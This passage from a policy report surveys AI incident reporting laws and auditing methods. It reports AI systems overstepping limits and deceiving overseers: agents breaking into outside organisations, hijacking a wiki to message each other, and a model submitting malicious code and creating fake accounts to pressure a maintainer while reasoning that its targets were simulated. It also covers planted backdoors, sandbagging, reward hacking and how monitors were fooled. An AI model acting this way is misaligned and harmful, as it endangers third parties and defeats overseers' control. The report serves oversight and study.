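| Follow-up | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, possible sharing with other officials, and an anonymised yearly summary |

Wei and Heim warn that a single reporting system rarely achieves both learning and accountability. People are less willing to describe their own mistakes to an agency that might fine them, so the two goals may need separate channels.

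They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, far above the share of adverse drug reactions that doctors usually report. Many AI harms are harder to recognise than a collision, which is a single physical event, so good reporting channels alone may not bring AI incident reporting close to that rate.

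Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a system modelled on the reporting of adverse events in medicine and transport. Its rules would specify which events to report, what information to include, who must report, to whom and by when, and what penalties and protections apply. At first, reporting would be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest. They argue that broad or vague duties could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the agency with poor reports.

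Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and an open channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. All three would use a common set of minimum requirements. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents, as transport safety boards do.

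These proposals differ mostly in where to start. McGregor would start with security, and Gailmard and colleagues would start with severity. Either proposal might not require anyone to report an error like the one in Green's medical record, but CSET's public channel would let her report it herself. CSET's design is therefore best suited to failures that users can see, though it would probably cost the most and bring in the largest number of unreliable reports.

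### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The table lists three legal duties to report serious incidents. The European duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Can the public report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not under this article |
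| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Yes |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists more specific deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline therefore depends on how the incident is classified. If the OECD monitor's AI correctly classified Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and the disruption was serious enough, the deadline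 would be two days instead of five.

Harm to health includes harm to mental health, so a delusion like Brooks's could qualify as a serious incident today. But the company would first have to recognise it as one, and OpenAI's support staff answered Brooks with advice about his settings.

Under a separate duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report to national market surveillance authorities. Its official start date was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed the main rules for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The postponed rules include those that define these systems as high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little effect on them before then.

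The European Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting form in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). The draft does not cover Article 55. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. A company that makes both the model and the chatbot will therefore deal mainly with one regulator.

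The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that members of the public will be able to report. The source for the 24-hour rule is an encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027.

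The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The man who ate bromide was seriously ill, but his case fits none of the four categories.

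California's office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. All the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders will get an anonymised summary once a year, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Editors of an incident database could not reconstruct an event from such a summary.

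### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the American state definition arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. Only the category on deception could apply, and it has three conditions:

- **The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer.** The agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. Public accounts did not establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
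- **This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it.** OpenAI was testing hacking ability, but apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **The event must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited.

They object that a developer may need to investigate an event before it can tell whether these conditions apply, although the report is meant to provide that information. A mandatory report has to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. It would not have to explain how hard the test environment was to escape or how long OpenAI took to notice. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report anything likely to change the government's or the public's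 understanding of the risks, including events involving unreleased models.

European law is also unclear about which incidents must be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to an exemption for testing before a product reaches the market. If that exemption covers an escape from a test, the law could miss failures of the most capable models before release, when ordinary users cannot see them either.

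The Commission is pursuing such cases anyway. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

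OpenAI has also filed a report about agents that took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to message one another. A Commission spokesperson would not disclose the filing date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly. OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, PYMNTS reports.

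### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills take different approaches. H.R. 9333, which three House members introduced on 18 June 2026, would create a voluntary programme. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would run the programme in consultation with the cybersecurity agency CISA, and would support a national database of vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. A substitute text dated 20 June would also have the institute work with industry, researchers and civil society on common definitions.

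H.R. 9477 would instead require designated developers of highly capable models to report incidents. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, they would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce and would face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence. The public would not be able to read the reports.

The voluntary bill covers more kinds of failure, including faults that have not yet hurt anyone, but companies could ignore it. It would also do little to remove the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes unless it protected those who report.

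### Open models and agents outside the rules

Laws aimed at frontier developers leave out many systems that can cause harm. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that New York's RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. A cheaper model can fall below the threshold even if someone connects it to a bank account or lets it control a computer.

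In one example, an experiment at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. The developers would have no logs from these local copies of their models and might never learn of an attack.

Matias and Zhang recommend basing the rules on how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate. They would extend reporting along the supply chain to the companies that build and deploy agents. They also want common standards for reports and investigations, cheaper ways to file, and strong rules on conflicts of interest, because current law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

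Wider reporting duties would bring in more reports but would not guarantee that they are accurate. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. An investigator who relied on an agent's own account of a break-in could therefore file a false report, even if it was complete and on time.

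## Hidden behaviour and what queries and weights reveal

Complaints, logs and incident reports depend on something already having gone wrong. A model can also have a harmful tendency that nobody has seen because the condition that triggers it has not yet arisen. Its users may truthfully report that it behaved well in every conversation they had.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built models of this kind to test auditing methods. One gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everybody else. Another slips messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data, such as artificial text for training other models. A teacher who used either model to plan lessons would see nothing wrong, even if she compared notes with a thousand other teachers.

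A larger sample of ordinary conversations doesn't solve this problem. Under the rule of three, a sample without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests like those it contains. If none came from an Anthropic researcher, the sample doesn't show how the model treats Anthropic researchers. Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model, as OpenAI does, has the same limit.

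A tendency of this kind is a hidden behaviour if the model also does not disclose it when asked. Researchers planted the two above, but a hidden behaviour can also arise by accident during training. The developer may then know no more about it than users do.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors cannot assess a model rigorously with black-box access alone. Nobody can try every input, so auditors choose the ones they expect to matter. They may miss a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. If a product has a filter in front of the model, auditors with only black-box access can't find out how the model would behave if the filter failed.

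An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model most strongly towards a harmful reply, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect answers and look for signs of pandering, while one with access to the weights can check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who call themselves liberal and users who call themselves conservative. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way. Few capable chatbots are likely to pass this test, though, because a model has to keep track of what a user said about politics to discuss it sensibly.

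Cen and Alur argue that any audit needs at least black-box access. An auditor who wants to know how a finished model behaves has to test it rather than study only its training data, training procedure or design, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. Queries also protect trade secrets, work before release and let an auditor run the same test on models with entirely different designs.

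Cen and Alur add that human recruiters could game an audit by hiding their real preferences, whereas the results of black-box AI audits are "guaranteed to be faithful to how ...". That assumption is reasonable for a simple hiring tool, but not for a model that can recognise a test.

The two positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur accept that queries are not sufficient for every audit. How much more an auditor needs depends largely on whether the rule concerns the model's average behaviour or its worst behaviour. If loss(x) is the harm in the model's response to input x, and η is the most harm that the rule allows, the two kinds of rule are

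average: mean of loss(x) over typical inputs ≤ η

worst case: maximum of loss(x) over all inputs that the rule covers ≤ η

Random queries can estimate a model's average behaviour, and more queries make the estimate more precise. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, requires comparing selection rates between groups. These rates are averages, and Cen and Alur think that queries and a suitable set of applicants are probably enough to check them. A ban on hidden behaviour is a worst-case rule, which must hold for every input. A single bad response can prove that a model breaks such a rule, but no number of good responses can prove that it complies, because the worst input may be one that nobody tried.

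The burden of proof therefore affects how much evidence the developer provides. If the auditor presumes that a model complies, a search that finds nothing clears the model, so the developer has a reason to hand over as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that it does not comply, the developer has to supply evidence that it does, and good responses alone will not be enough for a worst-case rule.

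### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether people can find it without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two such tests from 2025. In one, Marks and colleagues gave four teams with different levels of access a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking, and three of the teams found it. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging.

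The second result supports Casper and colleagues. The first is harder to interpret, because four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. A team also can't play the same game twice, because it would already know the answer.

AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh on each run. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights. They varied the training between copies and trained all 56 models not to admit the behaviour. In each run the agent, a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, examined one model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs on every model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. The table shows some of the results.

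| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model had to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
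| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools make the model write something other than a normal reply. A behaviour that doesn't appear when the model answers as an assistant may still appear when it writes in another role. The investigator had the model that favoured Anthropic researchers write the user's side of conversations, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one copy of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the behaviour with chat alone.

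Varied prompts seem to have mattered more than the techniques. The same three techniques did no better than chat when the investigator had to write its own prompts. It often ignored the techniques, and in two-thirds of the runs where it could give the model plain text to continue, it never did. The gains came when a second model generated the prompts in bulk. An ordinary chat window offers none of these techniques, so the rate for chat alone is closest to what a patient user could achieve.

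The results behind that average varied widely between behaviours. The investigator reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through chat alone, because these behaviours appeared in ordinary replies and identifying them did not require a confession. Users who know what to look for should be able to notice them too.

The investigator had more trouble detecting a similar-sounding behaviour, deferring to users even when they are wrong. It found this in 17 of 64 attempts using chat alone, compared with 41 of 64 when it could read the standard test conversations. To recognise the deference, it had to make a false claim and see whether the model corrected it.

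The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easily auditors can find it. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on written descriptions of the behaviour, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The hardest group of models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and none beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another set of models with planted biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often black-box audits succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79.

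Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one with a real hidden behaviour, so an auditor can't assume that a tool's 58% success rate on planted cases will hold for real ones. A run also counted as a success if it produced nine wrong guesses and one right one, but a real auditor would have to work out which guess was right.

### What internal activity can add

Some AuditBench tools read or change the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder separates this activity into many patterns, which researchers label by the kind of text that produces them. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's activity in words.

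These tools can point an auditor to the right subject. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. On one copy, the investigator found it in one of 16 attempts using chat alone. The sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to AI governance and criticism of government, and with this tool the investigator asked about AI policy and identified the behaviour in eight attempts. With the activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that generate varied prompts, neither of which uses the weights.

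Overall, the tools that use internal activity were less useful than varied prompts. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the two groups trained more strongly against confessing. The attempt to make models honest did the most harm because it led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

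The investigator could also miss useful evidence. One model wrote code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This should have been a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These results do not refute Casper and colleagues. An auditor with the weights can still send queries, so extra access does not reduce what a competent auditor could find, though it can distract a poor one. AuditBench did not test further training of the model or attacks calculated from its weights, which are both central to Casper and colleagues' case. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the same readings. Still, access to the weights does not necessarily make an audit more thorough.

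Auditors may learn more from a model's internal activity when they can compare it before and after a round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used such a comparison to infer the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. But training on one narrow subject may leave unusually clear traces, and a tendency that develops gradually during a model's main training could be harder to find this way.

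### Planted flaws in medical models

Queries worked much better in an audit of medical prediction models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on stroke patients' records. Each model uses 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to predict either death alone or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months.

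Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model. One predicted too little risk for one group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could not see the weights and could only make up patients and read the predictions.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Astra described two unflawed neural networks barely more accurately when it could see their weights as well as query them.

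Astra also reported far too many problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% of those failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. They had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but was too small to pass. A typical one described a jump that would move a patient's risk from 30% to about 33%, whereas the planted under-prediction would turn 30% into 14%. But 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang did not find in the model.

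A hospital that didn't know whether its model was flawed would have to check even the first item on each list. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but Astra also listed problems in 21 of its 24 runs on the unflawed models, and the first problem passed the check in only six of those runs. Liu and Yang recommend having software check every report against the model before a person reads it.

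Software can quickly check a claim that predicted risk jumps at age 70. Checking a claim that a chatbot subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, another of the AuditBench behaviours, takes much more work and some judgement.

Small prediction models are easier to audit than chatbots. An auditor can change one of the 25 inputs, keep the rest the same and see how the prediction changes. A chatbot has vastly more possible inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words, though most are nonsense. A chatbot's replies also vary, and someone has to interpret them.

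The medical flaws were also always active. Each under-predicted group made up 6% to 13% of the patients used for training, so a random sample of 100 patients would almost certainly include some of them. But random questions to a chatbot might never include one from an Anthropic researcher. Liu and Yang's prompt also listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written to look for those kinds found all 24 flaws. The study doesn't show how well Astra would have done without that guidance.

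### Faults that nobody could feasibly find

Casper and colleagues note that an auditor cannot guarantee how a black-box system will behave from a finite number of queries without making further assumptions. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved that a malicious trainer can plant a fault that no feasible amount of querying would reveal. For some simple kinds of model, the fault can stay hidden even from an auditor who can read all the weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve in a reasonable time.

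The result shows what a skilled and malicious trainer could do, but it is not evidence that any company has done it. It also does not show that accidental faults are as hard to find, since nobody designed them to escape detection. An auditor who suspects that someone planted a fault deliberately has good reason to look beyond the finished model, for example by screening its training data.

### When a model recognises a test

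Even a well-chosen query can give a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently. A model can also mistake real people for part of a test, as happened in an exercise AISI ran in July 2026.

UK AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*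 (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then let the model continue on a simulated internet, where it could not hurt anyone. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would cause harm and whether it was within the rules.

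After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Mistaking the maintainer for a simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Someone who had only asked the model about the attack would have got a sensible answer and learned little about what it would do.

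Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which any programmer who uses Claude might have. Another was that the date was 2026, although the model had been released that June. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

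AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
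| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because an easier target might have changed it. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, since about three-quarters of its runs hit a length limit before they were due to end.

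Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected a test much more often. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that AISI was testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, in only 2% of runs. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much came from being better at recognising tests.

GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as unreal may do things that it would not do to real people, so the 32% figure could overstate the danger. A model can also look safer than it is if it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

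AISI could investigate both problems because it had the models' full reasoning, which ordinary users do not get. Even full reasoning is incomplete evidence, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Auditors with white-box access can also alter a model's internal activity. In 2025, Hua and colleagues did this to make a model that behaved differently in tests act as though it were in real use.

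A model can wrongly describe its surroundings as simulated, as Mythos 5 did with the maintainer. OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal use of a model. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Such reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

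Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They could not test this properly without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

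## Training data, internal records and auditors' access

Anthropic's training records contain the details that Järviniemi and colleagues lacked. More conversations with Mythos 5 could not replace these records, and neither could its weights, which result from training but do not list the examples and rewards that produced them. Other safety questions have the same problem, and the table lists the best records for answering each one. All of these records require outside-the-box access.

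| Question | Why conversations and weights are poor evidence | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer train the model on? | A model can repeat some of its training text but can't reliably list its sources | The training datasets and a log of where each part came from |
| Did test questions leak into training? | A right answer can come from memory or from ability | A search of the training data for the test's questions and solutions |
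| Did anybody tamper with the data? | The effect may appear only under a condition that nobody tries | The data and a history of who added or changed it |
| What did training reward? | Different rewards can produce the same behaviour | The reward code, the graders' instructions and a sample of scored responses |
| How does the company use its models internally? | Outsiders can't use unreleased models | Internal usage logs and lists of what each agent may do |
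| How well does the company guard the weights? | The weights are the same whether or not somebody has copied them | Access logs and the results of security tests |
| Does the company's monitoring work? | The monitor is separate from the model | The monitor's code and settings, its alerts and the cases it missed |

### What training data can show

METR measures AI agents' abilities partly with a set of tasks called HCAST. METR says about 34% of these tasks have public solutions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* concludes that those solutions are almost certainly in the training data of leading models, which is a reasonable guess, but an outsider can't tell whether a particular developer filtered them out. Someone with access to the training data could search for the solutions, then compare the model's scores on leaked and clean tasks. If a model solved 80% of the leaked tasks and 60%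 of equally hard clean ones, its overall score would be about 67%, seven points higher than its score on the clean tasks.

Auditors who read the training data cannot always tell what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread the same way. The effect generally did not occur when the two models had different starting weights.

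A person could read every one of those lists of numbers without finding anything about owls. The useful record shows which model generated the numbers and whether both models had the same starting point. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so an auditor would have reason to ask for that record.

Reading the training data can work better against deliberate tampering. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that screening training data caught a planted loyalty that black-box audits missed. But the auditor may have to screen all of the data. They cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor. If 250 such documents were hidden among a billion, a random sample of a million would have a 22% chance of containing at least one.

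Records of what training rewarded can change how much people should trust other evidence. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses several of Anthropic's disclosures about its training, including that it exposed models' reasoning to grading, which can make the reasoning less reliable, and that it trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell whether it was graded during training.

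### Evidence that a company holds but has not found

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three cases by having AI search roughly 141,000 transcripts.

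That search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic therefore had evidence of the fourth incident for months without knowing it. Preparing records for METR led the company to look again, so METR's involvement made a difference whether or not METR was better at searching. The wider search is reassuring, but when Claude reads a transcript, it may miss some of the same things it got wrong when it acted.

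A safeguard can also fail for a long time without its owner noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous content.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI gave them access to its code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new weaknesses, and some of the agents' activity was not eligible for monitoring. Someone talking to one of the agents would have learned little of this. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in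 OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. It covers models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff could use. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, or models not acting as intended, was low.

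The argument has eight main claims. These four are central:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to evade monitoring.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic does not know about, is very unlikely.
- Unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations would do little harm on average.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it in most of the cases considered.

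Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic removed from the public one. They therefore had to rely on Anthropic for many of the underlying facts.

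A Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, summarises the findings of six people from METR. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This reason is less reassuring than Anthropic's because it weakens as models become more capable.

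They also found problems with two of the claims above. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert capabilities to judge whether a model could evade its monitoring. The benchmark missed some methods, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which models later did in real incidents. Some incidents also fitted the description of unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic had argued that such misalignment was unlikely, so the incidents cast doubt on its reasoning about similar cases.

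The internal version included real examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also thought models were more likely to sabotage safety research in two of the ways Anthropic had considered. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

A few real cases can outweigh a good test score. Suppose a public report says a monitor detected 90% of cases in tests, and the private version adds ten real cases, of which the monitor caught five. If the monitor caught 90% of such cases in general, it would catch five or fewer out of ten only about once in 600 sets. The true detection rate could be even lower than the ten cases suggest, because the company can't list cases that neither the monitor nor anyone else noticed.

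The reviewers also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk if there had been one. They recommended attacking the monitoring system from end to end to look for gaps, and adding to Anthropic's list of dangers the possibility that AI could undermine the company's own safety decisions.

METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's previous report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no", a small mistake that someone with only the summary could not have found.

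### More access and more redactions

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows what deeper access can add. Before Mythos 5's release, METR (2026) tested the model through the API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tests alone. Anthropic provided a little more evidence, which suggested that progress was roughly on trend.

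From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including data on computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

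Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

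The public and private versions of the risk report also gave different impressions of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. "About two" would have been more informative than the public wording, though that wording was not necessarily false.

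In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

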